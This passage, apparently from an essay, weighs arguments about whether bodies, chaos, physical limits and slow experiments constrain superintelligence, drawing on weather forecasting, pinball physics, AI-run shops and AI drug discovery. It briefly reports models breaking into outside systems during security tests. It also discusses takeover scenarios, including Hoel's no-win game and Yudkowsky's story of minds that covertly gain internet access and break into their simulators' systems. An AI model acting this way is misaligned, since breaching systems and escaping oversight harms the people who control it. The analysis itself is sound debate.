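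This is a plausible account of where the models' knowledge came from, but it changes the claim. The constitution claim is about what a body does while its owner thinks, and a store of text doesn't do anything. If a store of text counts as a body, then "intelligence needs a body" means little more than that intelligence needs information from creatures that have had one. A machine can meet that condition by copying files. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without such files, starting from the rules.

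Human writing leaves out much of what people know how to do with their hands, and learning from it is inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, helped by seeing and handling things. Language models can learn this way despite the inefficiency because they read so fast. Many models in 2026 have also learned from pictures and from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

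### Acting through software, money and people

A language model outputs text, but that text can trigger actions. Developers put the model inside a program that detects text in an agreed form, such as requests to search the web, run code or send an email. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then selects another step. With access to a bank account, such a system can order goods, and a driver will deliver them. Human managers often work in the same way; the owner of a building firm, for example, may have a hundred houses built without doing any of the physical work.

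Ma and Narayanan imagine a program of this kind that has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It sells code and small software tools over the internet, compares what each line of work brings in, and expands the most profitable. A cooperative person moves money and passes identity checks for it, but contributes no ideas. They conclude that the program needs no body, but it still relies on a person who has one and could refuse to help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the danger from an AI system depends not only on its abilities but also on the actions open to it, the people using it and the safeguards around it. In 2026 several companies' models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic (September 2026) reported the incidents involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

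The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do paid work that a person could do from home. It gives them real freelance projects, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short on most projects, but agents improved this much without gaining bodies, so the lack of a body was not the main thing holding them back in 2025.

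In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't, it sent alarmed messages to the security staff.

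In a second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly stopped losing money. But the shop's AI was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until someone told it that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

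Only one of these failures, the promise of a personal delivery, has much to do with lacking a body, and the shelves still got filled. The model's main weakness was that it tried to please its customers and accepted what they told it. A robot arm would not have fixed this, but more experience of being cheated might have.

### Whether skill needs practice in the world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an intelligence explosion inside a closed data centre is unlikely, even if AI does all the research needed to improve AI. He reasons that an AI gets good at what it has had a chance to practise, and that for most tasks the material for practice doesn't exist.

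Reed argues that programming is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, people have written only descriptions and advice. A model that has read a great deal about negotiation has seen little of what skilled negotiators do minute by minute. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there were no relevant examples.

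Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, for two reasons. First, machines in a data centre would have to judge their own progress by tests, and a test stops being a good measure once people aim at it (*Goodhart's law*). Reed mentions a set of programming problems on which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up what millions of customers will think of a product they have never seen. Reed compares an isolated superintelligence to himself playing a twelve-hour board game, when he has planned alone for weeks and finds the plans useless within minutes of meeting real opponents.

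One objection to Reed's argument is that a machine could leave the data centre with few skills but learn very quickly once outside. Reed answers that its designers, human or machine, could not tell which method of learning was best without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This answer is weaker than his other points, because a method of learning tested on one set of problems can carry over to very different ones, as it did when people learned to drive and fly.

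Simulators are also sometimes good enough, as they were for the astronauts who trained to land on the Moon. Reed's argument is much stronger for markets, politics and war, where the other side's reactions matter.

Reed expects superintelligence to come through a slow and expensive spread into the economy, and allows that AI companies might speed this up by running businesses of their own. Even if he is entirely right, superintelligence is only delayed, and how long depends on how widely people use AI. That spread is under way, and copies of a system can pool what they learn. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a machine could become all-powerful in secret, but a much weaker reason to feel safe about one that millions of firms already use.

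### Uneven abilities

Reed thinks AI is good at some things and bad at others mainly because of what it has practised. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel attribute this unevenness to more basic differences between AI and humans. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI has a different structure and history and its makers choose its goals. For the same reasons, they expect the unevenness to last.

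One of their examples is software that labels photographs, which can get a picture badly wrong after changes that no person would notice. In experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, though critics took the errors as proof that the software understood nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

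Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that humans can achieve their goals in only a narrow range of places, which is the point of the vacuum experiment. But they conclude only that it is unfair to judge any intelligence by how it performs outside the setting it depends on.

If they are right, people who wait for machines to become like humans before taking their power seriously may wait too long. The AI that ran the shop could have been an excellent programmer even though it sold its metal cubes at a loss.

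### What remains of the two claims

The claim that every intelligence depends partly on the workings of a living body, as a component and not just a support, is now hard to defend. Its defenders must either deny that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes intelligence or count a data centre as a body. Counting a data centre as a body is reasonable enough, but then machines already have bodies, and the claim gives no reason to expect less of them than of people. This argument doesn't count against the narrower claim that human thinking is partly bodily. People's tendency to think of feelings where models think of words slightly supports that claim.

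The claim that these systems depend on people and infrastructure is better supported. They need electricity and chips, and most of their knowledge comes from people. They also need people to stock shelves, drive vans and approve payments. That gives people some control, because a bank can freeze an account and a worker can refuse an order. But someone who receives instructions and a payment over the internet may not know or care whether a person sent them. In the San Francisco shop, the AI got physical work done by asking people to do it at an hourly rate.

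## Pinball and weather: what no intelligence can predict or compute

Some limits come from physics and mathematics and apply to every mind, whatever its body or tools. An AI can pay people to stock its shelves, for example, but nobody it could hire can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces. These limits are the strongest support for the limit claim, because more intelligence can't remove them. But a limit on what a mind can predict or calculate may not limit what it can do.

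### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out such a limit for a simplified table. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with gaps of at least L between them. The ball rolls without friction and never slows down. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine a ball heading for a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. A second ball follows a parallel path, a tiny distance e to one side. It meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle, and the difference is at least e/R. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so their paths now diverge by at least 2e/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

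new error = e × 2L/R

Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes 2L/R equal to 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by five or more. If the error at launch is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that the player expected to hit the middle of a disk may miss it.

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
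|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A millionth of the width of an atom | 20.5 |

The last row shows that a millionfold gain in precision would add fewer than nine bounces. Heninger thinks even that gain is impossible because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball, since the principle alone would let an 80-gram ball start with an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would allow about 22 bounces. Heat limits the precision sooner, because the vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks keep their surfaces from staying still to anything like 10⁻¹⁷ m.

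Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called *chaotic*. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that better measurements of such a system extend predictions only logarithmically. A superintelligence might design better cameras and predict a few more bounces of a pinball than people can, but it would soon reach the same limit.

### Two weeks of weather

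John von Neumann hoped computers would let people control the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled hearing him explain the plan around 1950. Computers would predict the stable parts of the weather, and people would give the weather a small push at its unstable points to send it in the direction they wanted. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, suggested people could also change the climate, for instance by spreading dark material on ice so that it absorbed more sunlight and melted. He expected such powers within decades and worried about how nations would use them.

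In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered how hard it would be to predict the weather when he tried to repeat part of a simulation. He typed in 0.506 from an earlier printout, but the computer had been using 0.506127. The new simulated weather followed the old for a while, then gradually diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

In 1969 Lorenz raised a worse possibility, that even endlessly better measurements might extend a weather forecast by only a limited time. Errors in the smallest swirls of air grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so measuring ever smaller swirls adds less and less time to a forecast. If one improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, endless improvements would add only eight days in total. In pinball, by contrast, each fivefold gain in precision lets us predict one more bounce, until physics prevents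 any further gain.

The usual figure for the limit on weather forecasts is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors doubled every five days in the Charney group's early model of the atmosphere. Later simulations gave a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

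Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model, on 732 starting times in 2020. They knew what weather had followed, so they could adjust each starting state until the forecast fitted. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of runs with a longer adjustment, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody can forecast this way in practice, because it requires knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also made up for GraphCast's faults. At four days, the same starting states reduced its error by 62% but another model's by only 21%. Still, the experiment suggests that the two-week figure may be too low for large weather patterns.

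### What AI forecasting has changed

Everyday forecasts fall well short of these limits, so better methods can still improve them much further. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that used to take about a decade. The model now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which helps forecasters see unlikely but dangerous ones.

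The hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) compared forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center at five days, but it was only about as accurate on their strength. In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

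Some earlier calculations had made this kind of success look impossible. By one estimate, a program that forecast from past records alone would need about 10³⁰ years of them, whereas today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that the program would search for a past day with almost the same weather as today, but the AI models learn general patterns in how weather changes.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the models also benefit from the detail missing from their records. They trained programs on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. Programs trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse than those of programs trained on only the large variables,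 sampled at longer intervals. A program can learn the average effect of small swirls without tracking them, which avoids the errors that tracking would introduce. Pangu-Weather, a real weather model, showed a similar trade-off. The version that forecasts in one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps did so for only 2 days.

The same is true beyond weather. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* points out that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without following each particle. If every small disturbance had large effects, no mind smaller than the universe could predict anything.

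### Control without long forecasts

Professional pinball players do consistently well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. The 12-bounce limit is real, but it hardly affects their scores because they play this way. Heninger's claim that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well" goes further than the mathematics, and his own description of professional play shows that it is wrong.

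A machine that could touch the ball could keep it among the disks. If the machine can correct the ball's course between bounces to within a millimetre, the error grows to five millimetres or somewhat more by the next bounce, and the machine then reduces it to one again. This could continue for thousands of bounces. The machine has to predict only one bounce ahead, much as a fielder who follows Chapman's rule keeps adjusting without knowing where the ball will land.

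Chaos can also reduce the effort needed to control a system. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that uses this. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular, repeating motions that it can't maintain by itself, just as a pencil can't stay balanced on its point. A controller waits until the system comes near the desired motion, then holds it there with tiny pushes. Experimenters soon did this with a vibrating metal ribbon. NASA had already used the same sensitivity to small pushes in space. It redirected an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, with small burns of leftover fuel and several passes of the Moon, and the spacecraft flew through the tail of a comet in 1985.

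Nobody has yet done this to a real storm. In 1961 an American aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and the research that followed, Project Stormfury, ran for about two decades without finding a reliable effect. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues tried to weaken a simulated cyclone by using its chaos. Earlier simulations had assumed perfect prediction, but their controller had only imperfect measurements and one-hour forecasts. Every hour for three days, it chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea.

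The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment. The best places to intervene were about 250 km from its centre, and each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean. But each intervention would have to remove about half a gram of water per kilogram of air, up to a height of about 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes, and the crew would have to repeat this elsewhere an hour later. Sawada and colleagues don't claim this is practical. Japan has a research programme to find ways of reducing heavy rain by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

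Feedback reduces the need for foresight, but it requires equipment that can act quickly in the right place. This partly supports the claim that body and location limit what an intelligence can do, because a clever machine with no equipment near a storm can't steer it. The machine may still be able to help people avoid the damage. Nobody could stop Hurricane Melissa from hitting Jamaica in 2025, but DeepMind's model helped the National Hurricane Center issue an early warning, which gave people time to prepare.

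Chaos might also protect people from manipulation. Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons can behave chaotically, and think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence could not predict a person's every response. But confidence tricksters can't either, and they still manipulate people by watching how a victim reacts, changing their story, and trying someone else if the victim walks away. Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, and a machine that dealt with millions of people could use those statistics.

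### The physical limits of computation

Physics limits how much a mind can calculate as well as how far ahead it can see. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation, enough to erase more than 200 million bits at that minimum. Even if each operation erases several thousand bits, the chip uses tens of thousands of times the minimum energy. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit.

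Other limits concern speed. In 1962 Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy to argue that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It would have to convert all its mass into energy, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even counting the many simpler steps in each of these operations, the chip is more than 10³⁰ times slower than Lloyd's laptop.

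No engineer knows how to get close to Lloyd's figure, and practical problems such as cooling will stop chips from improving long before they reach it. But these limits are no reason to expect machine intelligence to stop improving near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level intelligence on that little power.

### Too many plans to compute

Heylighen thinks machines won't seek power because they have no needs of their own, and supports this conclusion by counting possibilities. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ forms, or 10²⁰⁰⁰. In the real world, the number of things that might happen next has no limit. Heylighen infers that no machine could evaluate every plan for reaching a goal, and therefore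 that the standard argument that it would discover the usefulness of power must fail.

He is right that no machine could check them all. At Bremermann's rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could have processed about 10⁹² bits since the Earth formed. Those might be barely enough to list the chess games, but they are far too few for the answers.

Yet language models write good 500-word answers in seconds. A model that scores all 10,000 words at each of 500 steps makes five million evaluations instead of 10²⁰⁰⁰. Chess programs also beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen's argument therefore rules out exhaustive search, and with it any guarantee of finding the best plan. But a machine that seeks money or power only needs a plan that works.

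Heylighen accepts that language models get around the problem, but only by imitating people, whose values then guide the search. But a machine can also learn where to look without help from people, as AlphaGo Zero did. A program trained similarly to make money could learn which facts matter for profit without absorbing anyone's scruples.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The argument that led Landgrebe and Smith to their mistaken prediction about conversation also concerns the limits of calculation. They distinguish *logic systems*, such as a steam engine or the solar system, from *complex systems*, such as the weather, an animal or a crowd. A fixed set of variables describes a logic system, which behaves in a regular way and doesn't depend much on its surroundings. Complex systems differ in three ways:

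- New variables can appear, as when a child learns to walk.
- Observers can't rely on past patterns to continue, as anyone can see by watching children in a playground.
- Behaviour depends on context. A housefly becomes erratic when it is trapped behind a window pane, for example.

Mathematical models need fixed variables, and machine learning needs examples that represent what the machine will encounter later. Complex systems provide neither, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can engineer a machine that copes with them even as well as an insect does.

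This conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine can often cope with a system it models only roughly. Weather is one of their examples of a system that can't be modelled accurately, yet AI models now forecast it usefully about nine days ahead. Another is a self-driving car in central San Francisco traffic. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in the city since 2023.

They are right, though, that unfamiliar events are a weakness. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which AI weather models failed to predict extremes beyond anything in their records. A model can sometimes make up for this by learning from similar events in other regions, but there may not be any.

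Landgrebe and Smith might answer that humans and insects manage without mathematical models because they are complex systems themselves. That could be why people cope better than machines with some surprises. But machines that sometimes fail when surprised could still outperform people most of the time.

### Hoel's no-win games

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that even a machine 100 times as intelligent as a human at everything people do couldn't conquer the world. Intelligence decides a game, he says, only when everything else is equal. If the machine had to play chess with just a king and pawns, an ordinary player would beat it. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, it would probably lose consistently to great human players if it started 30 seconds late.

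Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent with few resources has to defeat all of humanity. Some game positions have no winning move, and he thinks this is one of them. He asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather.

Machines can now predict next week's weather fairly well, so that example is outdated. One of Hoel's readers also pointed out that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast. The chess example is better, though skill can overcome a larger handicap than most players would expect. A version of the chess program Leela trained to play without its queen has beaten grandmasters in fast games, but it would have no such chance with only a king and pawns.

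Hoel is therefore right that a large enough disadvantage defeats any intelligence, but the chess and StarCraft examples can't show how large a real machine's disadvantage would be. He compares the machine to a StarCraft player with a single drone on a map already full of human bases. The reader who made the point about weather noted that would-be world conquerors such as Genghis Khan started with vast resources. That reader still saw little to fear, because a machine could keep itself safe with far less risk than by trying to conquer the world.

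Another reader thought that a machine wouldn't have to fight its way up from one drone, because people might hand over control willingly. They could let AI make more and more of their decisions until they depended on it as much as they now depend on electricity. If the AI then had different aims, humanity would be the player in the no-win position.

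## Laboratory experiments: how far thinking can replace testing

A mind that can't calculate an answer can often find it by experiment, but then it has to wait for the result. In January 2020 Moderna drew on years of earlier research to design a Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Most of that time went on making the vaccine, giving it to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

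Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. In medicine and most other sciences, the benefit of greater intelligence depends on how much of the work is waiting.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, uses the word *thinkism* for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay *Thinkism*, on his website The Technium, considers a scenario in which a machine more intelligent than people appears on the internet. Within hours it works out how to design proteins that fold as it wants. It emails orders to laboratories, and two days later it has the parts for a tiny device that can build better ones. Kelly himself expects "not much" to happen the day after such a machine appears.

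Kelly argues that nobody knows enough about how cells age, for example, to work out the rest by reading and thinking. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He writes that even physicists 1,000 times as intelligent would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In a later essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he adds that simulations don't solve the problem. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check that the missing part doesn't matter. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, and that he could be wrong about the rest.

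He overstates his case about the physicists, because people can make new discoveries from old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity, his theory of gravity, without new observations of Mercury. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily, while others linked sluggish blood to Raynaud's disease, which makes fingers go cold and numb. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment. Doctors still had to test it, though they could have done so years earlier, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

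AlphaFold has also partly achieved what the scenario described for proteins. But it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and it has not led to the tiny self-improving factories in the scenario.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who used to work in biology, rejects both thinkism and the view that greater intelligence would add little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics to argue that a laboratory waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force without planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that limit the benefits of greater intelligence and suggests how some of these limits might loosen over time.

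| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months, and each may depend on the last | Experiments on cells could replace some of those on animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Better engineers could build a larger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The chemistry of the human body is hard to untangle | New tools can measure or change one part at a time |
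| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials | People could run trials better, or need fewer of them |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to hold powerful AI back at first, and then to matter less as it finds ways round them. He predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasons that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a method of editing genes. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years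 to see that they could edit genes with it.

This evidence is weaker than Amodei makes it sound. Successful scientists attract money and good students, so they may succeed again for reasons other than talent, and discoveries often look obvious afterwards. He also runs a company that sells AI. But his estimate could also be too low. He assumes machines somewhat better than the best scientists and 10 to 100 times as fast, and much better machines might find shortcuts he hasn't thought of. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

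### A formula for the speed-up

Steps that thinking can't shorten limit the total speed-up, even if thinking becomes instant. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, also covers thinking that is faster but not instant. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of the time a project needs, and that thinking becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same. Then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

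The term 1 − f is the share of the time that doesn't shrink. If a drug takes ten years to develop, with four spent on thinking and six on making and testing it, then f is 0.4 and 1 − f is 0.6.

| Speed of thinking | Length of programme | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 10 times faster | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times faster | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
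| Instant | 6 years | 1.67 |

Thinking that is ten times faster saves more than three and a half years. Making it instant after that saves less than five months.

### Fewer failures and parallel trials

The formula assumes that the tests stay the same, but a more intelligent team could also choose better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. Suppose a team tries one drug at a time, each programme takes ten years, and each drug has a one-in-ten chance of working. On average the team needs ten attempts, or 100 years. Instant thinking would shorten each programme to six years and the total to 60. If better thinking also raised each drug's chance to one in two, the team would need two attempts on average, or 12 years. The total speed-up would be more than eightfold, although each attempt would be only about 1.67 times as fast.

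Companies also test many drugs at once. If each of n drugs has a chance p of working, and the results are independent,

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A company needs to test 22 drugs to have a 90% chance of at least one success if each drug has a one-in-ten chance, but only four if each has a one-in-two chance. The tests take six years either way, so better choices save money more than time for a company that can afford 22 trials at once. But the results may not be independent. If all 22 drugs rest on the same mistaken theory of a disease, they will probably fail together.

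Neither method gets an answer in less time than one round of testing, but a better drug can shorten the round too. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A common rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is

patients in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ anyway. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one four times as effective needs 25.

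Even when a drug has a strong effect, finding its rare side effects takes many patients. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some experiments are slow because people are unwilling to use faster methods. Moderna gave half of its 30,000 volunteers a placebo and waited for enough of them to catch Covid-19 naturally. In its main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. Deliberately infecting the volunteers would have been faster, but doctors had no reliable treatment for those who became seriously ill. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months instead of nine. They would then have had to rely on signs of an immune response, because no one would yet have known whether the vaccines prevented illness.

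### How much a fast mind could infer

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a mind could learn from a little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humans play the part of the superintelligence. On an Earth where people like Einstein are common, stars all over the sky begin to brighten or dim, one every second, spelling out a message in binary code. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. Ten years later a second message arrives, and then a third. By then people have worked out that the messages are pictures from a universe with more dimensions than ours, and they have a rough theory of its physics.

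The senders turn out to be slow and not very clever, and the humans' universe is probably a simulation running on the senders' computer. Without ever raising suspicion, the humans persuade the senders to give them internet access, break into their systems and order the equivalent of proteins from their laboratories. They use these to build their own machines in the senders' world. All this takes half a billion years in the humans' time and three days in the senders'.

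Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. He argues that one bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and even a few frames of video contain millions of bits. There is a limit to what anyone can infer, but it is far beyond anything scientists achieve.

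A computational physicist who blogs as titotal answered in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless. Under Newton's law of gravitation, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is even smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder than the apples attract each other. A video of two falling apples seems to count against the idea that masses attract, since the apples fall side by side rather than towards each other. To reconcile the video with that idea, a machine with no information about the Earth would have to assume that something extremely heavy lay out of view, and it might instead infer that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship.

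This last example supports Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein began from the thought that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider general relativity, and it might. But considering a theory is much easier than knowing it is true. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's because of evidence such as Mercury's orbit and eclipse photographs showing that the Sun's gravity had shifted starlight by about 1/2000 of a degree. They needed telescopes to collect both, and a video of an apple contains no similar evidence.

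titotal had also chosen the illustrations with care. The apple and the grass in them came from computer graphics, made without Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's. Anyone who deduced either law from the pictures would have been wrong about how the pictures came to exist. If two different worlds would produce exactly the same picture, then no mind, however intelligent, can tell from the picture which world it is in.

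Even the humans in the story don't rely on thought alone. They read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders did, and they need the senders' laboratories to make anything. titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more data than two frames. An AI with internet access can read the results of millions of experiments, so it is more like the humans at the end of the story than at the beginning.

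### AI in laboratories

AI can also run experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way of making proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. The model chose the mixtures, robots prepared them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. Each reaction takes only hours and a drop of liquid, so the laboratory could run thousands at once. Over six rounds it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. OpenAI had not shown this for other proteins, and people still had to load the chemicals.

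*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that designed 92 nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, to stick to newer variants of the Covid virus. Researchers tested them in the laboratory and found two that were especially promising. The agents had narrowed an enormous number of possible molecules to 92, but they couldn't tell which of those would work best.

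In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The agents worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, about as many as a person works in ten years. The search was this fast because people had already collected and sequenced the DNA. But nobody knew in early October what the system does, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Biologists will probably have to put it into cells to find out.

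Credit for the result is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, though he didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and a molecule to act on it, to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Choosing them took about 18 months, during which chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules. Results from a trial in 71 patients appeared in June 2025, more than four years later. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people,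 and 12 weeks is short for a drug that patients may take for years.

Another company, Recursion, used AI analysis of cell pictures to choose an existing molecule to treat a disease of blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans suggested that the highest dose might be shrinking patients' lesions. No one could tell from those scans whether longer follow-up would confirm this. It did not, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

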